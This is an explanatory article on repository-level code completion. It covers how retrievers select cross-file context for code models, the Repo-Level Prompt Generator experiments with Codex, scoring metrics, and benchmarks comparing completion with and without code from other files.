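# Code completion with context from other files in the repository, and what happens when that context is unlike the training data

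## What a completion model sees, and what counts as unfamiliar context

In code completion, a language model for source code proposes what comes next when a programmer stops typing. It may propose the rest of the line, a function call, or sometimes a whole function body. Most software lives in a repository, a folder of files that import from and call one another, so the right continuation often depends on a file other than the open one. Repository-level completion tools therefore search the other files for relevant code and add it to the model's input. This input can look quite unlike the text the model was trained on, and how much that matters is an empirical question.

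*CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of a completion that depends on another file. A developer is writing a test for the class `CaseConverter`, which is defined in another file. The name of the test function suggests that the method under test is `convert_camel_to_snake`, and CodeGen-2B-mono, a Python code model, wrote a call to that method. The method is actually named `camel_to_snake`. When Ding and colleagues added the class definition to the prompt, the same model wrote the correct call. A more capable model would have had the same trouble with only the open file, because that file doesn't show which of two sensible names the author chose.

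The missing piece of code is the *target* (some papers call it the hole). Code before and after it in the same file is *in-file context*, and code in other files of the repository is *cross-file context*.

### Tokens, context windows and fill-in-the-middle

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings such as a word, a piece of an identifier or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability, over billions of tokens of text. To produce a completion, the software picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again. A completion $y_1, \dots, y_n$ after a prompt $x$ then has the probability

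$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The right-hand side depends on the prompt and the model's weights, which are part of $P$. When the model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change, the prompt is the only way to add a fact about a particular project, such as the name of a method.

A prompt can't exceed the model's context window, so when a repository is too long to fit, the completion system has to select which code to include. Python prompts in the benchmark of Ding and colleagues average 939 tokens for about 91 lines, or roughly ten tokens per line. Shrivastava, Larochelle and Tarlow (2023), in *Repository-Level Prompt Generation for Large Language Models of Code*, used a model that took prompts of at most 4,072 tokens, or some 400 lines. They noted that GPT-4 had since raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, and that about 70% of the repositories in their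 dataset were longer than that.

A model that predicts strictly from left to right can use only the code above the cursor, although a programmer who edits an existing file usually has code below it as well. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this at OpenAI by rearranging the training data. They cut a document at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, moved the middle to the end, and put a special marker token in front of each piece:

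$$(\text{prefix}, \text{middle}, \text{suffix}) \rightarrow (\text{prefix}, \text{suffix}, \text{middle}).$$

In *fill-in-the-middle* completion, the software gives the model the text before the gap (the prefix), the text after it (the suffix) and a marker that introduces the middle. The model still predicts from left to right, but it has both sides of the gap in its input, and it writes until it produces an end-of-text token. Models of 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters learned to do this from the start of training with no loss in ordinary left-to-right prediction. Teaching it to a finished model took a good deal of extra computation.

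### How retrieval builds the prompt

The program that picks pieces of the repository for the prompt is the *retriever*, and each piece is a *chunk*. Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Repoformer*, divide the usual procedure into indexing, query formation, retrieval and generation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, give concrete settings for completing a line:

1. A window of 20 lines slides down every file in steps of 10 lines, which yields overlapping chunks.
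2. The last 20 lines before the cursor become the query.
3. The retriever scores every chunk against the query and keeps at most ten.
4. The software pastes these chunks above the unfinished code, each with its file path, in rising order of similarity, so that the best match ends up nearest the cursor. They may fill half the prompt.
5. The model continues the text.

Ding and colleagues used smaller portions. They divided the code into 10-line chunks without overlap, searched with a 10-line query, and formatted the five best chunks, up to a total of 512 tokens, as code comments.

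The query in this design consists of the code before the target, but the most useful chunk may resemble the target itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the procedure more than once. The model drafts a completion, the software adds lines of the draft to the query, and the retriever searches again. The draft can contain useful search terms even if its arguments are wrong.

For the scoring step, Zhang and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which treats the query and the chunk as sets of tokens $S_q$ and $S_c$ and divides the number of tokens they share by the number that occur in either:

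$$J = \frac{|S_q \cap S_c|}{|S_q \cup S_c|}.$$

Ding and colleagues use BM25, a ranking formula from search engines. It adds up a score for each query word $w$ that occurs in a chunk $D$:

$$\text{score}(D) = \sum_{w} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w + k\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of chunks, $n_w$ the number that contain the word, $f_w$ how often the word occurs in this chunk, $|D|$ the length of the chunk and $L$ the average length. The constants $k$ and $b$ are commonly 1.2 and 0.75. The logarithm has the most influence on the score because it is large for a rare word and close to zero for a word that appears in nearly every chunk.

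In a toy example that illustrates the difference, the programmer has typed `self.result = CaseConverter().` and the repository's other files contain just four chunks. If we ignore punctuation and count each identifier as one token, the query has three tokens: `self`, `result` and `CaseConverter`.

| Chunk | Tokens shared with the query | Jaccard | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `class CaseConverter: def camel_to_snake(self, text)` | `self`, `CaseConverter` | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1.05 |
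| `self.result = None` | `self`, `result` | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.87 |
| `return self.result` | `self`, `result` | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.87 |
| `def close(self)` | `self` | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.11 |

Jaccard similarity ranks the class definition, the only useful chunk, below two other lines because it gives `self` the same weight as `CaseConverter` and penalizes the definition for its extra tokens. BM25 ranks the definition first because it gives rarer words more weight. `CaseConverter`, which occurs in one of the four chunks, has a weight of 1.20, while `self`, which occurs in all four, has a weight of 0.11.

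Real chunks differ less in length, but common words still cause trouble. In *Better Call Grep*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that frequent words such as `init` pulled irrelevant code into the prompt, and they added a re-ranking step that gives identifiers different weights. Jaccard is still a respectable baseline. In the *RepoBench* tests (2023), it generally retrieved better than a measure based on edit distance, which suggests that the words two fragments share matter more than their order.

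Retrieval also has to be fast, because programmers expect a suggestion within about half a second. Wang and colleagues timed BM25 retrieval at 0.04 seconds in a repository of 3,200 lines, 3 seconds in one of 82,000 and 97 seconds in one of 578,000. They instead have the language model write commands for ripgrep, a fast text-search tool, which took about 0.4 seconds to search the 82,000-line repository. In one of their examples, the code to be completed was a call to `self.deck.draw()`, and the class `Deck` was in another file. A retriever based on a graph of the code's dependencies ranked an unrelated piece of logging code first and the definition of `Deck` ninth, cut off partway. A plain search for the word "Deck" found the definition and several uses of it.

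### What Codex was

Some of the earliest evidence on cross-file prompts comes from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes the research version. The team took general text models from the GPT-3 family, with up to 12 billion parameters, and trained them further on 100 billion tokens of code. The data came from 54 million public GitHub repositories as they stood in May 2020. These contained 179 GB of unique Python files, and 159 GB remained after the team removed files that were probably machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits.

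This dataset consists of individual files, and Chen and colleagues mention no step that groups files from the same project. A training sequence may still have contained parts of several files. Bavarian and colleagues explain that developers of language models often join documents end to end, with a boundary token between them, and cut the result to the length of the context window. If OpenAI did this for Codex, two files from the same project would have appeared in the same sequence only by chance.

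A separate production version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, the completion tool that made Codex widely known. In August 2021, OpenAI also began offering Codex to outside developers through an API, describing it as proficient in more than a dozen languages (OpenAI, 2021). Academic researchers had only this API access, so they could send prompts and read completions but could not see the weights or training data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) records that the training data of code-davinci-001, one of the API models, is unknown. Shrivastava and colleagues, who used the same model, state that it was not trained on prompts with code from other files. This is a sound inference from what OpenAI had published about Codex, but nobody outside the company could check it.

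On 20 March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut down four Codex models three days later, according to its *Deprecations* page. In an email to customers, which a user copied into the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, the company gave the progress of the newer GPT-3.5 models as the reason. OpenAI's records list one of the four, code-davinci-002, a second time with a shutdown date of January 2024, so it may have stayed available longer than the others. In 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for a coding agent, released first as a command-line program in April and then as a cloud service in May. These are different systems from the 2021 completion model, and the experiments on that model can no longer be repeated.

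### Scoring a completion

If the target is `camel_to_snake(name)` and the model writes `camel_to_snake(text=name)`, the two calls do the same thing in Python because `text` is the name of the method's parameter. But three common measures each give this completion a different score.

*Exact match* is the share of completions identical to the original code. This one is not identical and counts as 0. *Edit similarity* gives partial credit:

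$$ES = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(\hat{y}, y)}{\max(|\hat{y}|, |y|)},$$

where Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The completion has five extra characters and a length of 25, so it scores 1 − 5/25 = 0.80. The *unit-test pass rate* depends on behaviour. The evaluator puts the completion into the project, runs the project's own tests and counts a pass if no test fails because of the change. Here the completion passes.

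The earlier wrong call, `convert_camel_to_snake(name)`, has eight extra characters out of 28, which gives an edit similarity of 0.71. It crashes because the method does not exist, yet its score differs from a working completion's by no more than a tenth.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem with BLEU, a text-overlap score from machine translation. They judged Codex by unit tests because the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. But unit tests require a project that runs, and they catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. Zhang and colleagues used unit tests only for function bodies, in small repositories that were easy to set up, and scored lines and single calls by exact match and edit similarity. Most work on short completions does the same.

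Exact match therefore understates how much of the output would work. Comparing prompts with and without cross-file context cancels some of this error, since it affects both sides. It probably doesn't cancel all of it, because code from the same project also exposes the model to the project's naming and layout conventions, and copying those can raise exact match without making any more of the code run.

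### Kinds of unfamiliar context

*Out-of-distribution* context is context unlike the model's training data. It can differ in arrangement, length or content, and a model may handle one kind of difference but fail on another.

An unfamiliar arrangement is ordinary code in an order or format that was absent from the training data. Shrivastava and colleagues built some prompts in which a list of text strings from a neighbouring file was followed directly by code from the current file, and others that placed the lines *after* the target above the lines before it. These prompts still improved Codex's completions. Whether an arrangement is unfamiliar depends on the model. Bavarian and colleagues trained their models partly on sequences that begin with the suffix, so those models are familiar with prompts that start with code from below the cursor, provided that the usual markers label it.

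A prompt has an unfamiliar length if it is longer than the sequences used in training, even if its code is commonplace. An example is a 6,000-token prompt for a model trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. Training often has several stages, and the maximum length can differ between them. Wu and colleagues took StarCoderBase, from a family with a window of about 8,000 tokens, and trained it further on sequences of up to 2,048. A 6,000-token prompt fits in the resulting model's window but is longer than any sequence in its last stage of training.

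Content is unfamiliar when it comes from a project, library or language that was absent or rare in the training data. For example, a company's private payment library is unfamiliar content whatever format it is presented in. Researchers who want to test models on such content cannot inspect the training data, so they look for code that is unlikely to be in it. Ding and colleagues used repositories created between March and June 2023, too late to be in the training data of many models of the time, and dropped any repository that shared an identical file with a widely used training set. Shrivastava and colleagues avoided GitHub and used Java projects from the Google Code archive. Both methods lower the chance that the test code was in a model's training data, but neither rules it out.

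Chunks of a private library pasted as comments above the current file may be unfamiliar to a model in both content and arrangement. One could not tell from a poor result on such a prompt which of the two caused it.

*Misleading* context, by contrast, looks normal and relevant but points to a wrong completion. For example, the repository may still hold an old copy of the `CaseConverter` file, from before somebody renamed `convert_camel_to_snake`. A chunk from that copy is short, well formed and on topic. It contains the class name, so Jaccard or BM25 may rank it as high as the current version. A model that makes good use of its context will then write the obsolete call.

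Such a chunk can be entirely in distribution, since public repositories are full of buggy code and code for superseded versions of libraries. Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained examples with subtle bugs than when the examples were clean, and that the gap grew with the size of the model. They thought the unfamiliarity of the buggy prompts was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs they expected to be common there, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos in programs that run but return a wrong answer.

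They did not count such bugs in the training data, so they have not measured whether this explanation holds. It does fit the way these models work. A model trained to predict the next token tends to continue faulty code as its training data would, often with more faulty code. In that case, the prompt does harm because it is familiar. By contrast, the mashed-up prompts of Shrivastava and colleagues are unfamiliar but useful. A fall in accuracy after context is added is therefore not enough to show that the context was out of distribution, and a filter that rejected odd-looking prompts would let the old copy of `CaseConverter` through.

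## Prompting Codex with code from elsewhere in the project

Shrivastava, Larochelle and Tarlow had no access to Codex's weights, so they built the Repo-Level Prompt Generator to change its input. They dropped part of the code above the cursor to make room for text from elsewhere in the repository, and trained a small separate network to choose that text for each target. On their Java test projects, this raised exact match from 58.73% to 68.51%. The improvement surprised them because Codex had not been trained on such mashed-up prompts, some of which hardly look like code.

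### The 63 prompt proposals

A *prompt proposal* is a recipe for finding extra text, given a cursor position and a repository. The authors wrote the recipes by hand after looking through their training projects for common coding patterns. Each recipe combines a source (where to look) with a context type (what to copy). There are ten sources:

- the current file
- the file with the parent class, which the current class extends
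- files that the current file imports
- sibling files, which are in the same directory
- files with a similar name, meaning that they share a part such as `User` in `UserReader` and `UserWriter`
- files with a child class of the current one
- the imports of the parent-class, sibling, similar-name and child-class files, which count as four separate sources

The seven context types are easiest to see with examples, most of which come from the paper:

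| Context type | What the recipe copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Later lines | everything below the target line, to the end of the file | |
| Identifiers | names in the code | `currentAssignment_` |
| Type identifiers | names of types | `DPAPParameters` |
| Field declarations | declarations of a class's variables | `double[][] mHijMujT_;` |
| String literals | text between quotation marks | `", value = "` |
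| Method names | names with their parameters | `public void InitializeToAssignment(int[] a)` |
| Method names and bodies | whole methods | |

The lines after the cursor apply only to the current file. They come in three versions, which take up 25%, 50% or 75% of the prompt. These three versions and five other context types give the current file eight proposals. Each of the nine other sources is paired with six context types, which adds another 54. The last of the 63 proposals is Codex's default prompt, the code above the cursor with nothing added.

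Many sources yield more than one file, so the system ranks them. For example, it ranks an imported file higher if the current file uses it closer to the cursor. The system then copies from the files in that order until the space runs out.

In one of the paper's examples, the cursor is after `mg.` in `AffinityPropagation.java`, and the original line continues with `InitializeToAssignment(CurrentAssignments())`. The method `InitializeToAssignment` belongs to an imported class, while `CurrentAssignments` appears in the current file. Codex got the line wrong with the default prompt, but completed it correctly when the prompt also included the imported file's methods and so contained both names.

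### Assembling the prompt

Codex took prompts of up to 4,072 tokens in these experiments, with 24 more for the completion. The proposal's text comes before the code above the cursor, so the prompt still ends where the programmer is typing. Each normally gets half of the prompt. If the proposal's text takes up less than half, the code above the cursor gets the rest. Whatever exceeds its share is cut off.

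The system adds very little formatting to the text it takes from other files. For lists of names or strings, it puts the class name in brackets before the items. Wrapping the text in a Java comment, as Ding and colleagues later did in Python, helped little. A prompt with string literals from a sibling file therefore starts with a series of error messages and labels, followed directly by the current file.

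### Learning which proposal to use

To get training data for the choice, Shrivastava and colleagues ran Codex on every applicable proposal for every training target and noted which ones gave an exact match. Often several did. They therefore trained the network to make 63 separate yes-or-no predictions per target, and not to name a single winner. For target $h$ and proposal $p$, let $y_{h,p}$ be 1 if the proposal worked and 0 if not, and let $\hat y_{h,p}$ be the network's predicted probability that it works. The binary cross-entropy

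$$\text{BCE}(\hat y, y) = -\,y \log \hat y - (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)$$

is small when the prediction is confident and right. For a proposal that worked, it is 0.11 at a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 at a prediction of 0.1. Training minimizes its average over all $N$ targets:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M_h}\sum_{p=1}^{63} T_{h,p}\;\text{BCE}(\hat y_{h,p}, y_{h,p}).$$

The mask $T_{h,p}$ is 1 if the proposal is applicable and 0 otherwise, and $M_h$ is the number of applicable proposals. For example, a class without a parent can't use any of the parent-class proposals. Without the mask, the network would be trained as if Codex had tried these proposals and failed.

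The network has two versions. One of them, RLPG-H, takes as input only the code around the target: the two lines above, the start of the target line and the two lines below. CodeBERT, a small pretrained code model with frozen weights, turns this window into 768 numbers, and two trainable layers turn those into 63 probabilities. Because RLPG-H's input doesn't include the text of the proposals, it can only learn that code that looks a certain way tends to benefit from, say, imported methods.

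RLPG-R also runs each proposal's text through CodeBERT and combines the result with the window by attention, a standard neural-network operation for relating two inputs. It does this because a text that shares names with the window may well contain the target. Both versions put the proposal with the highest probability into the prompt. Despite using more information, RLPG-R scored slightly lower over all test targets (67.80%). This may be because CodeBERT accepts much shorter inputs than Codex, so RLPG-R often based a proposal's probability on only part of its text.

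### The test projects

The data consists of 47 permissively licensed Java repositories from the archive of Google Code, Google's former hosting service. A model can sometimes reproduce a file it has seen, with or without a helpful prompt, so Shrivastava and colleagues avoided GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, and dropped every project that shared its name with one on GitHub. The data could still include a project that had moved to GitHub under a new name.

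They used 19 repositories for training the network, 14 for validation and 14 for testing. In every line that was neither blank nor a comment, they put the cursor at the middle character and made the rest of the line the target. No repository could contribute more than 10,000 targets. The test set has 48,288 targets, and two repositories that reached the limit supply two fifths of them.

Completing the second half of a line is fairly easy because the first half is given and the current file often provides enough context. Codex got 58.73% of these completions exactly right with its default prompt. The gains below are improvements over that baseline.

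### Results

| Prompt | Exact match, all test targets | Exact match, mean of the 14 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Default (code above the cursor) | 58.73% | 60.64% |
| Random context | 58.13% | 58.95% |
| Random context, most similar pieces | 58.98% | 60.04% |
| File-level BM25 | 63.14% | 64.28% |
| Other uses of the nearest identifier | 64.93% | 67.83% |
| Best fixed proposal | 65.78% | 68.01% |
| Proposal chosen by BM25 | 66.41% | 68.15% |
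| Proposal chosen by RLPG-H | 68.51% | 69.26% |
| Proposal chosen by RLPG-R | 67.80% | 69.28% |
| Oracle | 79.63% | 80.24% |

For random context, the system picks a random file and copies from a random line in it to the end. File-level BM25 ranks all other files in the repository by their similarity to the lines around the cursor. The identifier method finds other uses of the name closest to the cursor and copies each with two lines on either side. The best fixed proposal selects context the same way for all targets.

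The paper lists RLPG-H's gain of 9.8 points over the default prompt, a 17% relative improvement, among its contributions. Incorrect completions also came closer to the target, with the average edit distance falling from 30.73% of the target's length to 22.55%. Some of the improvement came from Codex relying less on comments. When it had little other context, it tended to make up a method name from the comment above, such as `DoOneRoundOfMessagePassing()`, when the method was actually `PassMessages()`. The added context also introduced some errors. In one case, Codex correctly wrote `converged_` with the default prompt but `hasConverged_` with the added context.

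The advantage of learning over a fixed recipe is less general than the averages suggest. RLPG-H beat the best fixed proposal by about 1,318 targets overall. The paper's results by project show that it led by 1,227 targets in `project-pt-diaoc` and 164 in `fswuniceubtemplates`, but the fixed proposal was slightly ahead in the other twelve projects combined.

No method was best in every project. In the small project `wicketbits`, plain file-level BM25 scored 84.48%, compared with 72.81% for RLPG-H and 83.02% for the oracle. BM25 can beat the oracle because the oracle selects only from the 63 proposals.

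RLPG-H also raised the exact match of code-cushman-001, a smaller model with half the context window, from 58.40% to 64.74%, although its training labels came entirely from code-davinci-001. If the proposals had relied on some quirk of code-davinci-001, they would probably not have worked so well on a second model. Both models belong to OpenAI's Codex family, though, so this is only modest evidence that the proposals would work with other models.

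### Lines below the cursor

The best fixed proposal contains no cross-file context. It fills up to three quarters of the prompt with later lines from the current file, which Codex's default prompt omits. This alone produced 7.1 of the 9.8 points that the learned choice gained. The gain doesn't depend on the line right after the target, which might give the answer away. When Shrivastava and colleagues skipped three lines, the proposal still reached 65.11%.

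Much of the headline result comes from in-file context that Codex would otherwise have lacked. File-level BM25 searches only other files, so its 4.4-point gain is a better indication of what they can contribute. That gain can't be added to the 7.1 points from later lines, because for many targets either text would supply the missing name.

A test at Microsoft Research supports the same conclusion. In *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran the released generator with SantaCoder, an open 1.1-billion-parameter model that supports fill-in-the-middle. The model had to write the rest of a Java method from each of 10,538 points in 100 repositories. They measured how often the project compiled with the new method, and how much of the original code the completion matched before first differing from it (prefix match). For both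 measures, they scored the best of six attempts.

| Prompt for SantaCoder | Compiles | Prefix match |
|---|---|---|
| Code above the cursor | 59.97% | 32.10% |
| Repo-Level Prompt Generator | 66.39% | 36.21% |
| Fill-in-the-middle, current file only | 68.23% | 36.12% |
| Fill-in-the-middle plus type definitions from the repository | 70.97% | 36.36% |

The generator helped this model too, even though its network had been trained on Codex's successes with much shorter targets. But fill-in-the-middle on the current file did about as well without retrieval. When Agrawal and colleagues added the files that define the types in use, another 2.7% of completions compiled, but prefix match barely changed. They did not combine the generator with fill-in-the-middle, so it is unclear how much the 63 proposals would add for a model that already has the code below the cursor. Judging by the last row, they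 would probably add much less than they did for Codex.

### What the oracle counts

The largest improvement in the paper, 36% relative, comes from an oracle that counts a target as solved if any applicable proposal leads to the right completion. No completion tool could work this way, because it would need to know the answer to tell which proposal succeeded. Shrivastava and colleagues rightly present the figure as an upper bound on what a perfect chooser could reach with these proposals.

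The oracle is weaker evidence that the added context is *useful*, because making many attempts raises such a score by itself. If a model had a 5% chance of hitting a target on each attempt, whatever the extra text, its chance of at least one hit in 30 independent attempts would be $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Real attempts overlap a great deal, so the actual effect must be smaller, but the number of attempts is realistic. The authors report about 230,000 requests to OpenAI for 141,269 targets, in batches of 20, which is about 33 prompts per target if the batches were full. The paper compares the oracle with one attempt at the default prompt. A fair comparison would have given random context as many attempts as the oracle had.

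How the software picked tokens also matters here. At a temperature of 0 it takes the most probable token, so repeating a prompt gives the same completion. At a temperature of 1 it draws at random according to the model's probabilities, so even the default prompt would solve more targets if it were run again. The 2022 preprint by Shrivastava and colleagues gives the temperature as 1.0. The final version gives 0.0 but reports the same success rates to two decimals. One of the two temperatures is presumably a mistake, and the oracle's lead is easier to trust if the true value is 0.0.

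When code-davinci-001 was limited to 2,048 tokens, the oracle reached only 61.90%, against 57.77% for the default prompt. The authors attribute this to relevant text being cut off. But code-cushman-001 had the same limit and almost the same default score, and RLPG-H reached 64.74% on it with one attempt per target. An oracle for one model is not an upper bound for another, but it is odd that the oracle scored lower here.

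### Jumbled prompts and random context

Shrivastava and colleagues call their results surprising because Codex had been trained only on prompts with its default context, and because most of the new prompts had no logical order and some did not resemble meaningful code. They suggest that relevant context can help as long as it is in the prompt "in any form".

The best fixed proposal partly supports this. It gained 7.1 points even though it places the end of a file above its beginning, an order that ordinary files don't have. String literals are a more extreme case. In the chart of the 20 most successful proposals in the preprint by Shrivastava and colleagues, the first four use the current file, followed by methods and identifiers from sibling files. String literals from sibling files are twelfth, and the default prompt is seventeenth. If the chart is ordered by success rate, as it appears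 to be, then string literals from a sibling file were on average better than the extra in-file code they displaced.

Prompts that mixed more fragments also did far better than the default prompt. Dividing the space for added text among the ten proposals that RLPG-H ranked highest gave an exact match of 65.53%, 3 points below the result with one proposal. Some of the drop must come from giving the best proposal less room.

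However, these experiments measure only the net effect of the added text, which may help through its content and do harm through its odd arrangement and by pushing out in-file code. A net gain means that the help was larger, but the arrangement may still have done harm. Isolating the effect of the arrangement would require presenting the same content in a familiar and an unfamiliar form. The trial with Java comments comes closest, and it changed only the wrapping.

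Random context gives another estimate of the harm, because its content should help little. It lowered exact match by only 0.6 points, from 58.73% to 58.13%. The unfamiliar arrangement and the loss of in-file context together therefore appear to do little damage on average. This is the study's most reassuring result for anyone worried about out-of-distribution prompts, but it needs some qualification.

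Random context led to a net 288 fewer exact matches, about 274 of them in one small repository, `qwikioffice-java`, where the exact match rate fell from 70.21% to 46.13%. In the other thirteen projects, gains and losses almost cancelled out. Other kinds of added text also hurt in `qwikioffice-java`, where file-level BM25 scored 64.41% and choosing a proposal by BM25 scored 58.17%. RLPG-H scored 69.86%, close to the original 70.21%. One possible cause is that the files are long and repetitive, which would make the code higher up in the same file the best guide, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

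In-file code was also cut less often than the even split of the prompt suggests. With RLPG-H, the code above the cursor exceeded its share of the prompt for only 27% of the targets. The proportion is probably similar for random context, in which case most targets kept all of their in-file context and had random text added in front of it. The small average loss is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a long file is cut to make room for other context.

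The random text was also not very unusual. It was ordinary Java from somewhere in the project, followed by the current file. Codex may have seen similar text in training if OpenAI concatenated unrelated files, as is common. A list of bare identifiers is less like ordinary training text, and the baselines did not include a random list of identifiers.

Finally, random code from the same project contains some useful information. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) has a cleaner control, with newer models and Pharo, a little-used programming language descended from Smalltalk. The researchers made 2,185 gaps in code that developers had added in real commits, and first gave the model only the method around each gap. They then put other methods in front of it, either those the developer had changed in the same commit or an equal number of random methods from the repository. These additions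 did not displace any in-file code. Scores are in ChrF, which measures the overlap in short character sequences between the completion and the original on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Method only | With random methods | With methods from the same commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, further trained on Pharo | 60.05 | 65.66 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 52.52 | 62.70 | 69.36 |
| Mellum 4B, further trained on Pharo | 56.99 | 52.11 | 62.88 |

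Relevant methods were clearly better, but random ones still helped both Qwen models by 5 to 10 points, presumably because they show the project's names and conventions (and, for a rare language, its syntax). Mellum, a small completion model, got worse. Codex usually had much of the current file already, so it had less to gain from such hints than a model given only a single method. Still, random context may have helped Codex on some targets. The 0.6-point loss is net of any such gains, so it is an upper limit on the harm only if there were none.

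This evidence supports a narrower form of the paper's claim fairly well. When Codex completed half-line Java targets, the harm from unfamiliar arrangement rarely outweighed the benefit of relevant content. RepoFusion, by Shrivastava and other colleagues, examines whether training a model on such prompts improves its completions further.

### Possible overlap with the training data

Shrivastava and colleagues concede that some of the Google Code projects may have been in Codex's training data after all. They argue that this would favour the baseline. Codex trained on files in their normal order, so the default prompt would be the best way to get it to reproduce a memorized file. The true gain from the proposals would then be larger than the measured gain.

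This argument is reasonable for the comparison between the default prompt and the learned choice, because overlap would mostly raise the default score and leave less room for improvement. It is less convincing for random context. A model that has memorized a file may complete it correctly whatever context is added, since the prompt still ends with the code above the cursor. The small loss from random context could therefore understate how much unfamiliar prompts would hurt Codex on a new project.

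## Benchmarks that compare completion with and without cross-file context

The Codex experiments used one research group's test projects and one company's models. From 2023, several groups published benchmarks, fixed sets of targets on which anyone can test a model. In RepoEval, RepoBench, CrossCodeEval and Long Code Arena, a frozen model can be tested on the same target with only the current file in its prompt and then with code from other files added. The added code usually raised exact match, often by 5 to 15 percentage points. This happened even though the models had never seen cross-file context in that format, as Ding and colleagues point out about their own tests.

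The size of the gain depends a great deal on which lines the makers of a benchmark pick as targets.

### Choosing targets and keeping answers out

Zhang and colleagues built RepoEval to test RepoCoder. They drew 200 random lines from each of eight Python repositories, skipping comments, repeated lines and lines of fewer than five tokens. A second set has 200 calls per repository to functions or classes defined in that repository. A third set has 373 function bodies of 3 to 30 lines, all with unit tests, from six smaller repositories. To guard against memorized answers, they used only repositories created after 1 January 2022, because the training data of the models they tested ended in 2021. But a random line may not need context from another file. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo completed 40.56% of the random lines correctly from the current file alone.

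The *RepoBench* team looked for lines that use something imported from another file of the same repository. It divided its targets into three groups:

- the first line in a file that uses a particular import, which is the hardest case because no earlier line shows how to use it
- a later line that uses the import
- a line that uses no code from other files, as a check that the extra context does no damage

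The test code comes from 1,075 Python and 594 Java repositories created between February and August 2023.

CrossCodeEval has the strictest test of whether a completion needs another file. Ding and colleagues replace an imported class with an empty one and run a static checker, a program that finds errors in code without executing it. If they empty `CaseConverter`, for example, the checker reports that `camel_to_snake` does not exist, so the name must come from the other file. They then put the cursor at a random token earlier in the line that uses the name, and the model has to finish the statement. They include only the first use of each name, since later ones could be copied from the first.

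Ding and colleagues used two more filters to remove easy targets. They dropped any target that appeared word for word in another file, because a retriever could supply it directly. They also ran a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, with only the current file and removed every target it got right, which was less than 10% of the total. This left 9,928 examples in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. Annotators checked 100 of the Python examples and judged that about 99% contained a name that required another file, and that only 2% were predictable from the current file.

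Removing the targets that one model completed correctly also lowers similar models' scores without retrieval. StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter open model from the same family, rose from 8.82% to 15.72% on Python with retrieval. If the filter removed a tenth of the targets, and StarCoder would have completed all of them correctly with or without retrieval, its scores on the unfiltered set would have been about 18% and 24%. The gain in points would hardly change, but the relative improvement would fall from 78% to 35%. A doubling or tripling of accuracy on CrossCodeEval therefore depends as much on the filter as on retrieval.

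*Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024) addresses a leak that remains in the other three benchmarks. Suppose a programmer writes a function `load_config(path, strict)` and later calls it from a second file. If a benchmark uses the finished repository to test completion of the line that defines the function, the retriever can find the later call, which didn't exist when the programmer wrote that line. The call reveals the function's name and number of arguments. *Long Code Arena* therefore selects commits that added a new Python file and uses the repository as it stood before each commit. Nobody has measured how much this leak raises scores on the other benchmarks.

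They also sort the target lines by whether the functions and classes in them come from the project as it stood before the commit, other files added in the same commit, or the current file. Other groups contain lines with very common functions, uninformative lines such as comments and print statements, and the remaining lines. Using snapshots does not prevent memorization. The projects have at least 1,000 commits each and the new files date from 2022 and 2023, so a model from 2023 may have trained on some of them.

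### Scores with and without other files

All the scores in this table are exact match on Python code, with the year in which the benchmark appeared.

| Benchmark | Targets | Model | Current file only | With code from other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval (2023) | Random lines | GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.56% | 55.31% |
| RepoEval (2023) | Calls to the repository's own code | GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.06% | 47.69% |
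| RepoBench (2023) | First use of an import | Codex (code-davinci-002) | 26.75% | 32.12% |
| RepoBench (2023) | First use of an import | StarCoder | 32.19% | 31.40% |
| CrossCodeEval (2023) | Statements that need another file | GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.88% | 10.77% |
| CrossCodeEval (2023) | Statements that need another file | StarCoder | 8.82% | 15.72% |
| Long Code Arena (2024) | Lines that use the project's own code | CodeLlama-7B | 32% | 49% |

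On CrossCodeEval, Ding and colleagues also tried retrieving code with a query that contained the correct answer. GPT-3.5-turbo then solved 15.72% of the targets, and StarCoder 21.01%. No real tool could search this way, but the result suggests that better retrieval would improve completion further. Most targets remained unsolved, partly because even this query does not always find the right code.

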